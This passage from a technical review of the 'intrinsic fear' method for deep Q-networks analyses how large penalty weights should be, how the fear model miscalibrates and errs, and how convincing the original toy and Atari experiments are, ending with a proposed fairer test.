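where $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest rewards in the task. The *diameter* $D$ is the longest that an episode can take on average, over all starting states and all policies that eventually reach an end. The *controllability* $C$ measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of a safe ending. It is 1 if those choices fully determine the ending and close to 0 if chance almost entirely determines it. The definition takes the smallest difference in safety between any two policies, so it makes sense only if one ignores pairs that are equally safe. Otherwise two equally safe routes to the same goal would make $C$ zero.

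In the paper's simplest example, every step costs 1, the goal is two steps away and an unsafe state is one step away. If entering the unsafe state costs only 1, the agent goes there because that ends the episode sooner. Here $D$ is 2 and $C$ is 1, so the formula requires a penalty of more than 2, which is exactly when the longer route becomes better. The penalty has to grow with $D$ because an agent can save more by ending a longer episode early. It also has to grow as $C$ shrinks, because a careful choice then prevents fewer disasters, so each one must count for more.

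Nangue Tasse and colleagues' formula is best understood as giving a penalty that is always sufficient but sometimes larger than the task needs. They claim that any smaller penalty leaves the optimal policy unsafe for every reward function, which can't be right. Suppose one step leads either to a goal worth 1 or to an unsafe state worth −1. The formula gives a penalty of 2, but the agent already prefers the goal without it. Their own example also shows that a smaller penalty can be enough when chance plays a large part.

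Computing $D$ and $C$ requires knowing how every policy performs, so in practice they set the penalty to the difference between the highest and lowest values that the agent has estimated so far. They tested this on a small grid with lava, where a quarter of the agent's moves were random. Among fixed penalties between 0 and 5, small ones produced unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning, while the estimated penalty balanced safety and learning speed well. The estimate grew as the moves became more random. In a harder simulation, where a robot had to reach a goal without hitting hazards, agents trained with this method collided far less often than those trained with three standard algorithms, but earned lower rewards.

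The formula doesn't apply to Adventure Seeker, where every ending is a fall, but the practical estimate allows a rough comparison. With Q-values between 0 and about 90, it would set a penalty of about 90 for a fall, more than twice the weight of 40. But intrinsic fear also penalises the steps before the fall. A player that goes straight through five states with fear scores near 1 loses up to 200 points on the way and 40 at the end. The estimate should therefore be compared with the whole penalty for approaching a catastrophe, not $\lambda$ alone. By the same calculation, the Atari agents lost at most 3 points.

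### Caution without a fear penalty

An agent with correct values may keep its distance from a catastrophe without any penalty for being near it. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (Chen, 2026) shows this in a model whose state is the distance to a catastrophe. At each step, the agent chooses between a safe action, which changes the distance by a fixed amount, and a risky one, which can raise or lower it. The reward equals the change in distance. Catastrophe ends the process and has a fixed negative value, but states near it carry no penalty.

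In one example, the safe action gains 1, while the risky action gains 24 with probability 0.65 and otherwise loses 30. The risky action gains 5.1 on average, so an agent that looked only one step ahead would always take it. The optimal agent takes the risky action except in the 30 states nearest the catastrophe. There it takes the safe action, because a single loss could cause the catastrophe and end all its future gains.

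The behaviour reverses when both actions lead towards catastrophe. In another example, the safe action loses 16, while the risky action gains 30 with probability 0.4 and otherwise loses 50, for an average loss of 18. The optimal agent gambles in the 16 states nearest the catastrophe. The safe action would certainly end in disaster on the next step, whereas a lucky gamble postpones it, and discounting reduces the weight of a later disaster. The catastrophe in this example has a value of −100,000, so even a very large penalty doesn't make the agent play safe. In all 69 settings of this kind that Chen tried, the agent gambled in the states closest to catastrophe.

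Tabular Q-learning learned both patterns from experience. Its value estimates correlated with the exact values at 0.98 in the first example and 1.00 in the second. The model has only one dimension and two actions, and Chen leaves deep networks to future work. But the results suggest that a fear penalty mainly compensates for a DQN's errors. An agent that could keep accurate values near the edge would not need the penalty for tasks like Adventure Seeker, where a fall already forfeits all future reward.

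The second example also illustrates a problem with large fear weights. If the penalty exceeds the reward throughout a wide danger zone, an agent deep inside it gets a negative net reward on every step, as Chen's agent does when both actions lead towards catastrophe. The agent may then get a higher return from a risky shortcut out of the zone than from a slow and careful exit. A larger weight strengthens this incentive because it increases the penalty for each extra step in the zone.

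### Finding a weight for a new task

Since the penalised optimum earns at least $J(\pi) - \lambda z(\pi)$ for any policy $\pi$, a designer can estimate how much reward a weight might sacrifice before training with it. The calculation also works with a real fear model if the average fear score replaces the time in the zone. The designer runs the best available policy without exploration and records its average reward and average fear score. If these are 0.6 and 0.02, a weight of 1 can reduce the average reward by at most 0.02 per step relative to that policy, and a weight of 10 by at most 0.2. At a weight of 30, the possible loss equals the full reward of 0.6, so the bound no longer guarantees any reward. The calculation is valid only for a fixed fear model, so the designer should repeat it as the model changes.

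The lower end of the range is harder to calculate because it depends on how noisy the DQN's values are. The designer can estimate this noise by training the same agent from several random initialisations and comparing the Q-values of the two actions at states near the edge of the danger zone. The penalty should change the gap between the actions by several times the typical difference between runs. If that requires a weight above the upper end of the range, increasing the weight won't solve the problem, and the designer should first try a narrower danger zone or a more stable DQN.

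Within the remaining range, a few trial runs with weights spaced by factors of about three should show where catastrophes stop becoming rarer. The smallest weight that reaches this point is best, since a larger one reduces reward without preventing more catastrophes. Some later methods adjust the weight during training to keep the agent's fear below a set limit. With either approach, the phase-in should be proportionally longer if the fear model needs more catastrophes before its scores are reliable.

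## What the fear model's errors do to the policy

A fear model learns from a limited number of catastrophes, so some of its scores will be wrong. A *false alarm* is a high score for a safe state, and a *miss* is a low score for a dangerous one.

### One example of each on the hill

False alarms can keep the agent out of useful states. Suppose the fear model on Adventure Seeker wrongly gives every position from 0.8 up to the danger zone a score of 0.01. With a penalty weight of 40, the agent loses 0.4 per step there. Turning round at 0.9 earns only about 0.15 more per step than turning at 0.75, so the agent should stay lower down. It then gathers no new evidence that the higher positions are safe, so the false alarm can persist. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) describes a similar pattern, in which agents that learn about risk as they explore overestimate the risk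 of failure, and this discourages them from exploring further.

A miss can make the agent less safe than having no fear model. Suppose two paths lead up the hill, one along the cliff with a 1% chance of a fall and one across ice with a 5% chance. A fall loses the agent about 130 points, counting the lost future reward and the final penalty of 40. The ice path is therefore worth about 5.2 points less, and an agent with accurate Q-values takes the cliff path. But if every fall so far happened on the cliff path, the fear model may give the ice a score of 0. If the scores along the cliff path then add up to more than 0.13, the penalties there exceed 5.2 points and the agent crosses the ice instead.

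If the fear model fails to flag ice as dangerous, the agent's next fall on the ice adds examples of that danger to the danger buffer. Experience can therefore correct a miss, but only after a catastrophe. A false alarm can keep the agent away from the experience that would correct it.

### Why balanced batches inflate the scores

Even a perfect classifier gives inflated scores if half of every training batch comes from the danger buffer. Let $p$ be a state's true risk, meaning the chance that a catastrophe follows within the danger radius, and let $q$ be the share of all stored states that carry a danger label. The score $F$ that minimises the training loss satisfies

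$$\frac{F}{1-F} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-q}{q}$$

If 1% of stored states are dangerous, the last factor is 99. A state with a true risk of 5% has odds of 0.053, which become 5.2 after multiplication, and the score is about 0.84. With a penalty weight of 40, the effect at several levels of risk is as follows:

| True risk | Score from balanced batches | Penalty | Penalty if the score equalled the risk |
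|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.09 | 3.6 | 0.04 |
| 1% | 0.50 | 20 | 0.4 |
| 5% | 0.84 | 33.6 | 2 |
| 50% | 0.99 | 39.6 | 20 |

A smaller penalty weight would lower all these penalties but leave their ratios wrong. The penalty for a state with a 50% risk is only 18% higher than for one with a 5% risk, so it gives the agent little incentive to move from the riskier state to the safer one.

Inflated fear scores can also help, because they make small risks visible early. If 1% of the stored states were dangerous, the graded scores on Lipton and colleagues' successful Cart-Pole runs corresponded to true risks of only about 0.1% to 1%.

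The fear model's scores also drift upwards while the agent is safe. Suppose the buffers hold 100,000 states, 500 of them dangerous, and the agent has visited one kind of state 10,000 times, ten of them just before a fall. The true risk is 0.1% and the score is 0.17. The agent then spends 9.9 million safe steps elsewhere. The old visits are now a tiny part of the safe buffer but still 2% of the danger buffer, so the score rises to 0.95 without any new evidence about that state.

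### Correcting the inflation

Solving the equation for the true risk gives

$$p = \frac{qF}{qF + (1-q)(1-F)}$$

In a network that ends in a sigmoid, the same correction is to subtract $\log\frac{1-q}{q}$ (about 4.6 when $q$ is 1%) from the sigmoid's input. The correction also removes the upward drift if the program recalculates $q$ from the current buffer sizes. *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification* (2024) describes an equivalent formula for classifiers whose training data includes only a sample of the more common class.

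The formula assumes that sampling changed only the proportions of the two classes. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) finds that the formula repairs the damage when the training data leave out common examples, but not when they include synthetic rare ones, because those also change what the rare class looks like. The formula should apply to a danger buffer, since it holds real states. However, a network trained on the same few hundred danger states thousands of times may memorise them, and adjusting for class proportions won't fix that.

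The designer should therefore test the corrected scores on episodes that the fear model hasn't trained on. About one in twenty states with a corrected score near 0.05 should precede a catastrophe within the danger radius. If the proportion is different, a common remedy is Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve from the scores to the observed outcomes. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, warn that Platt scaling suits a model trained on rebalanced data only if it would also have worked on a model trained on the full data.

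The penalty weight needs retuning if the fear model's inflated scores are corrected. At a true risk of 5%, the weight would have to rise from 40 to about 670 to keep the penalty at 33.6. Anyone who corrects the scores but keeps the settings that Lipton and colleagues published will get a much weaker penalty.

Small changes of scale can matter a lot. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) tested a robot whose safety filter rejects actions when their learned risk score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold from 0.1 to 0.05 raised the share of unfinished tasks from 4% to 70% and improved safety only marginally. A fear penalty has no sharp threshold, so it should respond less abruptly to such changes, but the result is still a good reason not to treat an arbitrary score as a probability.

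### Danger labels caused by exploration

The true risk depends on how the agent behaved when it collected the data. On the eleven-position hill, a walker at position 10 falls on its next step half the time if it moves at random, one time in twenty if it explores at the usual final rate of 0.1, and never if it follows a good policy without exploration. The danger buffer keeps examples from all these stages, so many of its entries may record a random move that the agent would no longer make.

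These labels still fit the shortest-path definition of danger, but they overstate the final policy's risk. The designer could store the exploration rate with each state and give less weight to falls that followed a random move. This makes sense only if the agent will eventually stop exploring, because the edge is dangerous for it as long as it explores.

*DUGM-R* (2026) avoids the ambiguity in a navigation system for robots. Its training procedure freezes the main policy, runs it for 50,000 episodes without random actions, and only then trains a network to predict collisions. The predicted risk therefore refers to one fixed policy. *DUGM-R* still describes the output as an uncalibrated score, because training weighted the two classes differently. Intrinsic fear can't use this procedure directly, since its policy and fear model learn together.

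### The theorem on classification error

The bound for a perfect fear model doesn't cover any of these errors. Lipton and colleagues' second theorem compares two policies. One is optimal with the true fear scores $F$ and the discount factor $\gamma$. The other is optimal with estimated scores $\hat F$ and a possibly smaller discount factor $\gamma_{\text{plan}}$, which makes the agent plan over a shorter horizon. The loss is how much less the policy with estimated scores earns per step, on average, after subtracting the *true* fear penalties. Except with a small probability $\delta$, the loss is no larger than a constant multiple of

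$$\frac{\mathrm{VC}+\log(1/\delta)}{N}\cdot\lambda\,\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma_{\text{plan}}} \;+\; \frac{\gamma-\gamma_{\text{plan}}}{1-\gamma_{\text{plan}}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of training states, and VC is the *VC dimension*, a measure of complexity equal to the largest number of states that the available classifiers can label in every possible way. The loss from classification errors shrinks with more data and grows with the penalty weight and the complexity of the fear model.

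The proof separates the effect of the shorter horizon from the effect of the wrong scores:

1. **Shorten the horizon.** Rewards are at most 1, so changing the discount factor changes the value of a policy by at most $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma_{\text{plan}}}$. Multiplying by $1-\gamma$ to get an average per step gives the last term of the bound.
2. **Compare the policies at the shorter horizon.** Write $\pi$ for the best policy under the true scores, $\hat\pi$ for the best under the estimated ones, and $V_F$ and $V_{\hat F}$ for values under each set of scores. Then
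$$V_F^{\pi}-V_F^{\hat\pi} = \bigl(V_F^{\pi}-V_{\hat F}^{\pi}\bigr)+\bigl(V_{\hat F}^{\pi}-V_{\hat F}^{\hat\pi}\bigr)+\bigl(V_{\hat F}^{\hat\pi}-V_F^{\hat\pi}\bigr)$$
The middle bracket can't be positive, because $\hat\pi$ is optimal for the estimated scores. The outer brackets each evaluate a single policy under both sets of scores.
3. **Add up the wrong penalties.** Within each outer bracket, the penalties differ by $\lambda|F-\hat F|$ per step. Discounting turns this into at most $\lambda/(1-\gamma_{\text{plan}})$ times the average error.
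4. **Bound the average error.** A standard result on learning classifiers limits it to $3{,}200\,(\mathrm{VC}+\log(1/\delta))/N$.

### How much the theorem guarantees

The constant 3,200 makes the guarantee weak at realistic sample sizes. A network with one input and 128 hidden units has 385 parameters. If we use that number as a rough stand-in for the VC dimension, $N$ must exceed about 1.2 million before the bound on the average error falls below 1. A bound of 1 or more guarantees nothing, because two scores between 0 and 1 can never differ by more than 1. With a penalty weight of 40, the bound on the resulting loss per step falls below 1, the whole range of the reward, only after about 50 million states.

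A simpler classifier needs far less data. On Adventure Seeker, a rule that marks everything outside one interval as dangerous has a VC dimension of 2. With $\delta = 0.05$, the bound on its average error falls below 1 at about 16,000 states. The large number therefore comes more from the generality of the theorem than from the difficulty of learning where the cliff is.

Planning over a shorter horizon doesn't rescue the bound. Let $E$ be the loss from classification errors when $\gamma_{\text{plan}}=\gamma$, and let $x = (1-\gamma)/(1-\gamma_{\text{plan}})$. Ignoring constants, the whole bound is

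$$xE + (1-x)$$

This is a weighted average of $E$ and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\gamma_{\text{plan}} = 0.9$, $x$ is 0.1, so an $E$ of 20 becomes 2.9. But the average can fall below 1 only if $E$ is below 1, and then shortening the horizon makes the bound worse. In their appendix, Lipton and colleagues reach the same conclusion for small errors and recommend $\gamma_{\text{plan}}=\gamma$. For large errors, the bound is lowest at a discount factor of 0, but they advise against using that value because the formula gives only an upper limit on the error.

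The proof also relies on conditions that the algorithm doesn't meet:

- It assumes non-negative rewards when it compares the two horizons. After subtracting a fear penalty of up to 40, rewards can be strongly negative. This objection disappears if both discount factors are equal.
- It treats fear scores as yes-or-no classifications, while the real scores are graded. Its rate of $1/N$ also requires that some available classifier makes no errors. On Adventure Seeker, the same position can enter both buffers, so no classifier can match every label.
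- It assumes that the training states come from the distribution that the final policy visits. Balanced batches violate this, and so do old states from earlier policies. Consecutive states also resemble each other, so a million steps provide much less information than a million independent samples.

The appendix partly addresses the mismatch between policies. Each new fear model learns from states visited under the previous one, but its errors matter on the states that the next policy visits. Lipton and colleagues therefore add a term proportional to

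$$\lambda\int \left|\omega_{t+1}(s)-\omega_t(s)\right|ds$$

where $\omega_t(s)$ is how often the policy at update $t$ visits state $s$. If an update moves 1% of the agent's time from some states to others, the integral is 0.02, since the change counts once where the agent leaves and once where it arrives. With a weight of 40 and equal discount factors, this adds 0.8 to the loss per step. (The printed term omits the factor $1-\gamma$ that applies to the rest of the bound, and without it the addition would be 80.) More data can't reduce this term. It is largest when a policy suddenly moves from the foot of the hill to the top, which is when the agent most needs the fear model.

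Another limitation is that the theorem weighs false alarms and misses equally. If a policy spends 1% of its time in danger, a fear model that scores every state 0 has an average error of only 1%, even though it misses every dangerous state.

### How the agent exploits misses

The fear model's average error can also be misleading because the agent chooses which states to visit. Suppose ten routes are equally dangerous and should all score 0.5, but the model's errors are random, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. If the routes are otherwise equal, the agent takes the one with the lowest score, which is about 0.35 on average. With a weight of 40, the penalty is then about 14 instead of 20.

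*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) measured this kind of bias by comparing agents' learned predictions of their future safety costs with actual costs averaged over 1,000 episodes. Two established methods consistently predicted costs that were too low, so dangerous states looked safe. A DQN with a fear penalty should have the same problem even if its fear model is exact. Its target takes the largest of several noisy Q-values, which tends to overstate future reward and therefore understate future penalties.

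Their remedy resembles intrinsic fear in that it stores unsafe states and adds a cost to any state similar to them. Adding a fixed amount to every cost estimate instead lowered performance, and adding 5 led to more violations than adding 3. A uniform increase doesn't help the agent tell dangerous states from safe ones. Unlike intrinsic fear's danger buffer, their memory holds only unsafe states from the previous version of the policy. This keeps the examples relevant to the agent's current behaviour, but discards the older ones that intrinsic fear needs to prevent relapses.

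*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves a related result for agents that plan with a learned model of their environment. Some exploitation of the model's errors is inevitable if the agent can choose from a rich enough set of policies. However, the paper describes small, rare errors as unlikely to matter for safety. One defence for a fear model is to train several networks and use the highest score, which makes misses rarer but false alarms more common.

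### Measurements with imperfect danger scores

*Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* gives the clearest measurement of a permanent false alarm's effect. One agent received a fear penalty that never switched off completely. Its episodes lasted 61 steps on average, compared with 115 for an agent without fear. The paper attributes the shorter episodes to the constant penalty for staying alive, which gave the agent the same incentive to end the episode early as an untrained fear model does.

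In *Seeing Before Colliding*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) took danger scores from a ready-made vision-language model, which compared camera images of a simulated racing car with descriptions of danger. They counted an episode as a catastrophe if its collision cost exceeded four times the allowed budget. With one learning algorithm, adding the score directly to the collision cost raised the catastrophe rate from 13% to 20%. In another setting, they used the raw score to adjust the penalty weight during training, and the rate reached 47%. They blame noisy spikes in the score.

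Reducing the score's influence on ambiguous images lowered the average collision cost on the hardest track from 40.2 to 30.5, but the return also fell, from 63.8 to 48.4. The same adjustment weakened a separate bonus for good driving, which probably explains part of the lost return. These figures come from only three training runs per method. Still, the results show that an informative danger score can make an agent less safe if training does not discount the scores for ambiguous images.

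Some designers deliberately accept false alarms to avoid misses. In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a cost function that should catch every known unsafe example and flag a set share of safe ones. They combined it with simulated future steps and an existing learning method. Over 17 tasks, the average safety cost fell from 10.70 to 0.60, while the average reward fell from 0.50 to 0.14. The simulated steps contributed to the improvement, so neither change can be attributed to the false alarms alone.

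False alarms also appear where a model has to extrapolate. In *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026), a planner had to steer round an obstacle using a network's estimates of the distance to danger. The planner reached the goal safely when the network had trained on the whole area. When the network had trained only on the near side of the obstacle, the planner stopped short to avoid unsafe regions that didn't exist. A fear model has the same weakness on any part of the hill that the agent hasn't visited.

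Purely random false alarms can be much less harmful. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gave language-model agents danger warnings in five small grid worlds and added false warnings on up to half of the safe steps. Performance in two of the worlds didn't change, because the real hazard was easy to distinguish from the noise. In a third, it fell from 43 to 35 once the false-alarm rate reached 10%. These agents reasoned about the warnings instead of learning from a numerical penalty, so the result may not carry over to a DQN.

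Research on training language models has tested the two kinds of error more systematically. In this research, an automatic checker rewards correct answers, and rewarding a wrong answer corresponds to a miss by a fear model. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) finds that rewarding wrong answers does much more harm than failing to reward right ones, even when the total amount of error is the same, and that errors which depend on the model's own behaviour do more harm than independent noise. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) varies both error rates between 5% and 50% and finds no general reason to prefer one error over the other. Its best scores ranged from 0.91 to 0.78, and the lowest came when both rates were 50%.

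The kind of error may explain the disagreement. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such experiments, concludes that systematic errors behave much like noise if the model can't exploit them for reward. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) shows that when the model can exploit the errors, their rate is a poor guide to the damage. A checker that accepted wrong numerical answers on only one side of the correct value did more damage than one that accepted them on both sides, even though the range it accepted was half as wide.

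A fear model can stay accurate on the old buffers while the agent moves to a dangerous path that the model has missed. The most useful test is therefore to train the agent against the fear model, collect the states the agent now tends to visit, and compare the model's scores for those states with what happens next.

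## Judging the experiments on toy problems and Atari games

Lipton and colleagues wanted intrinsic fear to stop an agent from repeating disasters it has already learned to avoid, and to help it learn faster. On all five tasks they tested, a DQN with intrinsic fear earned more reward than one without it. But most of the evidence concerns faster learning. Only the toy tasks provide much evidence about repeated disasters, and there the two agents differ in more than the fear model.

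### From two toy tasks to five

The first version of the paper, from November 2016, covered only Adventure Seeker and Cart-Pole. Lipton and colleagues acknowledged having results only on toy models, but expected the same failures wherever reward rises up to the point of disaster. Their example is a robot barber that earns more for a closer shave. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, listed the paper among work on safe exploration at a workshop on reliable machine learning.

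The 2017 version added three Atari games. Its abstract claims improvements on Seaquest, Asteroids and Freeway, but its introduction mentions only the first two, so Freeway was probably a late addition. The 2018 version kept the same five tasks and extended the theory.

The paper was also submitted to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, in 2017 and again under a new title in 2018. A workshop listing and two submissions don't show that referees found the experiments convincing. Readers can look for the referees' objections and the replies on OpenReview, the public site where ICLR posts its reviews.

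Most of the results are curves, and the text gives few numbers:

| Task | Reward with fear | Catastrophes with fear | Numbers in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adventure Seeker | Unbounded once the falls stopped | None after the first few episodes | All agents stopped dying within 14 runs |
| Cart-Pole | Higher | Fewer | A few hundred in the better runs, against 4,000 to 5,000 for a typical DQN |
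| Seaquest | Higher | Similar | None |
| Asteroids | Higher | Fewer | None |
| Freeway | Rose as the agent learned | No comparison in words | Plain DQN scored 0 |

### Fourteen runs on Adventure Seeker

"Runs" here almost certainly means episodes, because Lipton and colleagues add that the reward was unbounded afterwards, as it would be in an episode that never ends. Every episode of Adventure Seeker ends in a fall, so no agent with fear fell more than 14 times. With a danger radius of 5, each agent's fear model learned from at most 70 danger states. So little data was probably enough because the danger depends on a single number, the player's position.

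However, the plain DQN also quickly stopped falling. It failed later, when its policy drifted back to moving right everywhere. The figure of 14 therefore shows only that the agents with fear learned fast. The evidence about relapses is that these agents didn't start falling again before training ended. The strength of that evidence depends on how long training lasted, which isn't given in the text.

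If the replay buffer holds a million transitions, then after 500,000 steps it still contains every fall, so forgetting can't have begun. After 20 million steps the buffer has replaced its contents twenty times, and an agent that hadn't fallen in all that time would be strong evidence for the method. Training evidently lasted long enough for the plain DQN to relapse, so the comparison is informative. But a penalty that only made relapses several times rarer could appear to eliminate them over the same period.

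### A few hundred catastrophes on Cart-Pole

The Cart-Pole figures compare the better agents with fear to a typical agent without it, so the apparent reduction in catastrophes, at least tenfold, may overstate the benefit of fear. For example, if four agents with fear had 200, 400, 4,000 and 6,000 catastrophes, the better two would average 300, but all four would average 2,650, less than a twofold improvement on a DQN with 4,500. Lipton and colleagues say that other agents with fear did badly, but not how many or how badly.

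These figures also come from agents with the short danger radius, which Lipton and colleagues later lengthened to 20. They report that agents with intrinsic fear far outperformed plain DQNs on both toy tasks, but they give no catastrophe totals for the longer radius. The only Cart-Pole figures therefore come from the better runs at the shorter radius.

According to the abstract, DQNs with intrinsic fear "solve the toy environments". A total of a few hundred catastrophes doesn't show whether they did, because that depends on when the catastrophes happened. An agent that drops the pole 300 times in its first 50,000 steps and never again has solved the task, but one that drops it 300 times at regular intervals over three million steps has only become better at it.

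Lipton and colleagues also made this change to the agent with fear without describing any similar effort to improve the plain DQN on Cart-Pole, such as trying other learning rates or buffer sizes. Some of the difference may therefore reflect the extra tuning that the new method received.

### The penalty for the disaster itself

On the toy tasks, the agent with fear receives a penalty for approaching a catastrophe and the full penalty weight $\lambda$ for the catastrophe itself, while the plain DQN receives neither. The paper never compares these agents with one that receives only the penalty for the catastrophe itself, so we can't tell from its comparisons how much the fear model contributed.

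The final penalty on Adventure Seeker is 40, which could matter a good deal. Suppose a player is at position 0.99 and surviving is worth 90, with a discount factor of 0.99. A step right ends in a fall about half the time, so its expected target without a penalty is about 45.5. A step left ends in a fall only about 2% of the time, so its target is about 88. Subtracting 40 for each fall lowers these targets to about 25.5 and 87, which widens the gap between the actions from about 42 to about 62.

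Further down the hill, the final penalty has little direct effect. A player at 0.95 that steps right almost never falls on that step, so the penalty affects its choice only through the DQN's estimates for later positions. But the fear model can give positions around 0.95 a substantial score. If it really helps, the learned policy should turn back earlier and recover more easily after drifting uphill.

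Saunders and colleagues' results suggest that the final penalty alone wouldn't be enough, since their agents kept causing catastrophes despite much larger penalties. But they tested different algorithms and tasks, and their penalties did make catastrophes much rarer. A reasonable guess is that an agent with only the final penalty would perform somewhere between the two agents in the paper, but we don't know where. A designer needs to know that to decide whether a fear model is worth building.

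Replaying catastrophes doesn't settle this either. Lipton and colleagues report that it failed to improve on the DQN, but they don't describe giving that agent the final penalty. If it had no penalty, replay could only teach the agent that a fall ends its future rewards, whereas the agent with fear learned that a fall also brings a penalty of 40.

### What the Atari agents knew about losing a life

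The final penalty is less of a problem in the Atari comparisons. The penalty weight was only 0.5, and only the last death ended a game. The agent therefore received the final penalty once per game, and nearly all its other penalties came from the fear model.

The agent with fear had information that the plain DQN lacked. Lipton and colleagues counted each lost life as a catastrophe, so the fear model learned which moments led up to one. For the plain DQN, losing any life but the last was an ordinary transition to another screen, and the only harm it could learn about was the loss of later rewards.

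A DQN can get information about lost lives without a fear model if its targets treat each lost life as the end of an episode, as in Mnih and colleagues' 2015 DQN. A plain DQN trained this way would be a better baseline, because any remaining advantage of intrinsic fear would have to come from the fear model's early warning rather than from the life counter.

### Why Seaquest shows more reward but no more safety

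In Seaquest, the agent with intrinsic fear earned significantly more reward than the plain DQN but had about the same catastrophe rate. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the agent may have reached policies under which it had a strong incentive to accept catastrophes in exchange for reward.

The size of the penalty makes that plausible. If training clipped each reward to 1, as Mnih and colleagues did, one fish earns 1 and a step at a fear score of 0.1 subtracts 0.05. The agent can then stay at that score for up to 19 steps per fish and still gain reward overall. Such a penalty discourages risks that earn nothing, such as drifting past a fish without firing, but not risks that earn more than the penalty takes away.

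Suppose the plain DQN shoots 20 fish in every 1,000 steps and dies twice, once while hunting and once for no good reason. The DQN with intrinsic fear avoids the needless death but hunts twice as much, so it shoots 40 fish and dies twice while hunting. Its reward has doubled and its death rate hasn't changed. It dies half as often per fish, but that doesn't help a designer who wants fewer deaths per hour.

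No policy earns more in the original game than the one that is optimal without the penalty, so the penalty can't have raised the reward by making a better policy optimal. The plain DQN must have been well short of that optimum, and the agent with fear must have come closer. The fear score may have given the DQN more frequent feedback than the game did, or the difference may be due to chance variation between runs. Either way, the result supports the claim about faster learning but not the one about safety.

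It also shows why higher reward can't replace a count of catastrophes, even in a game where the agent loses points for dying. Catastrophes have to be counted per step. If every game ends after the third death, every completed game contains three catastrophes, so a count per game wouldn't show that one agent is much safer than another.

Among the Atari games, Asteroids gives the clearest support for the method, since the agent with fear earned more reward and had fewer catastrophes. The game may suit the method better than Seaquest does, because a ship can destroy asteroids from a distance, so an agent can avoid danger without giving up many points. But the text gives no figures for either measure, so readers can't tell whether the improvement is large enough to matter.

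### Freeway and the baseline that never scored

In Freeway, a chicken gets a point each time it crosses a busy road. Lipton and colleagues report that the plain DQN scored nothing within their time limit of a few thousand episodes, while the agent with fear improved rapidly.

A score of zero is unusually low for a DQN that has had enough training. Mnih and colleagues' 2015 DQN averaged about 30 points per game on Freeway, while random play scored 0. A full game lasts a little over two minutes, or roughly 8,000 frames, so 3,000 full games would come to about 24 million frames. That is more than the ten million frames used in their first Atari runs, but far fewer than they used in 2015. The comparison therefore shows that intrinsic fear helped a DQN that hadn't yet learned to score, but not whether it improves one that can already play.

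Random exploration works poorly in Freeway because the chicken moves up and down about equally often and rarely gets all the way across. Until it does, the plain DQN has no rewards to learn from. Its first success may depend on which action the untrained network happens to rate highest, because an agent that mostly moves up will get across repeatedly, despite some collisions. Results could therefore vary greatly between training runs.

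It isn't obvious why fear should help the chicken cross the road. The chicken is safest on the pavement where it starts, so a fear of cars gives it a reason to stay there. Perhaps the penalties changed the Q-values enough to make the agent repeat one action for longer, which happened to carry the chicken across. If so, anything else that kept the chicken moving might work just as well.

The labels are a more serious puzzle. Lipton and colleagues write that the agent has three lives in all three games, but Freeway has no lives in the Arcade Learning Environment, the standard simulator they used. A collision knocks the chicken back, and the game ends when the clock runs out. A detector based on the life counter would never report a catastrophe, so the danger buffer would stay empty.

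The Freeway experiment may have detected collisions by some means that the paper doesn't describe, in which case the fear model could have learned about cars. Or it may have treated the end of the game as a catastrophe, as the 2016 algorithm does with every ending. The danger buffer would then contain the last moments before time ran out, which have nothing to do with traffic. Without knowing which happened, we can't count the Freeway result as evidence that learning about danger helped.

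### How many agents, and who trained them

The text doesn't give the number of agents trained for each result. This matters because deep reinforcement learning often produces very different agents from the same settings, as it did on Cart-Pole with intrinsic fear.

Suppose fear has no effect and half of all agents relapse whatever their training target. With one agent of each kind, there is a one in four chance that the plain DQN relapses and the agent with fear doesn't. With three of each, if exactly three of the six relapse, the chance that all three are plain DQNs is one in 20. With five of each and five relapses, it is one in 252. If every plain DQN relapsed on Adventure Seeker and no agent with fear did, the result could therefore be convincing with quite a small number of agents, but readers need to know that number.

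Detecting a partial improvement requires many more runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting that intrinsic fear lowers the share of relapsing agents from 50% to 20%, an experimenter would need about 40 agents with it and 40 without. Millions of steps from one agent can't replace these separate agents, because catastrophes within a run tend to cluster and share a cause.

All five comparisons also come from the group that proposed the method. A replication would need to combine a DQN with the same kind of fear model, trained on the agent's own catastrophes. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* constructs its danger examples instead, so its results don't test the claim that intrinsic fear prevents a DQN from relapsing.

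### A fair test

Adventure Seeker is the best place to start, because it is cheap to simulate and the policy is easy to inspect. The test should compare at least these versions of the DQN:

| Version | Penalty for a fall | Penalty before a fall | Extra replay of falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DQN | None | None | No |
| Final penalty only | $\lambda$ | None | No |
| Large final penalty | $\lambda(1 + k_r)$ | None | No |
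| Final penalty and replay | $\lambda$ | None | Yes |
| Hand-written zone | $\lambda$ | $\lambda$ inside a fixed zone | No |
| Intrinsic fear | $\lambda$ | $\lambda F(s')$ | No |

The large final penalty equals the most that an agent with fear can lose by walking straight over the edge. With a fear weight of 40 and a fear radius of 5, that is 240. If the agent with the large final penalty relapses but the agent with fear doesn't, the timing of the penalty matters as well as its size.

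The replay version is the test for forgetting proposed earlier, which reserves part of every DQN batch for old falls, but it adds the $k_r$ transitions before each fall. The DQN then trains on nearly the same old experience as the fear model. If this DQN avoids relapses as well as the agent with intrinsic fear, the second network is unnecessary.

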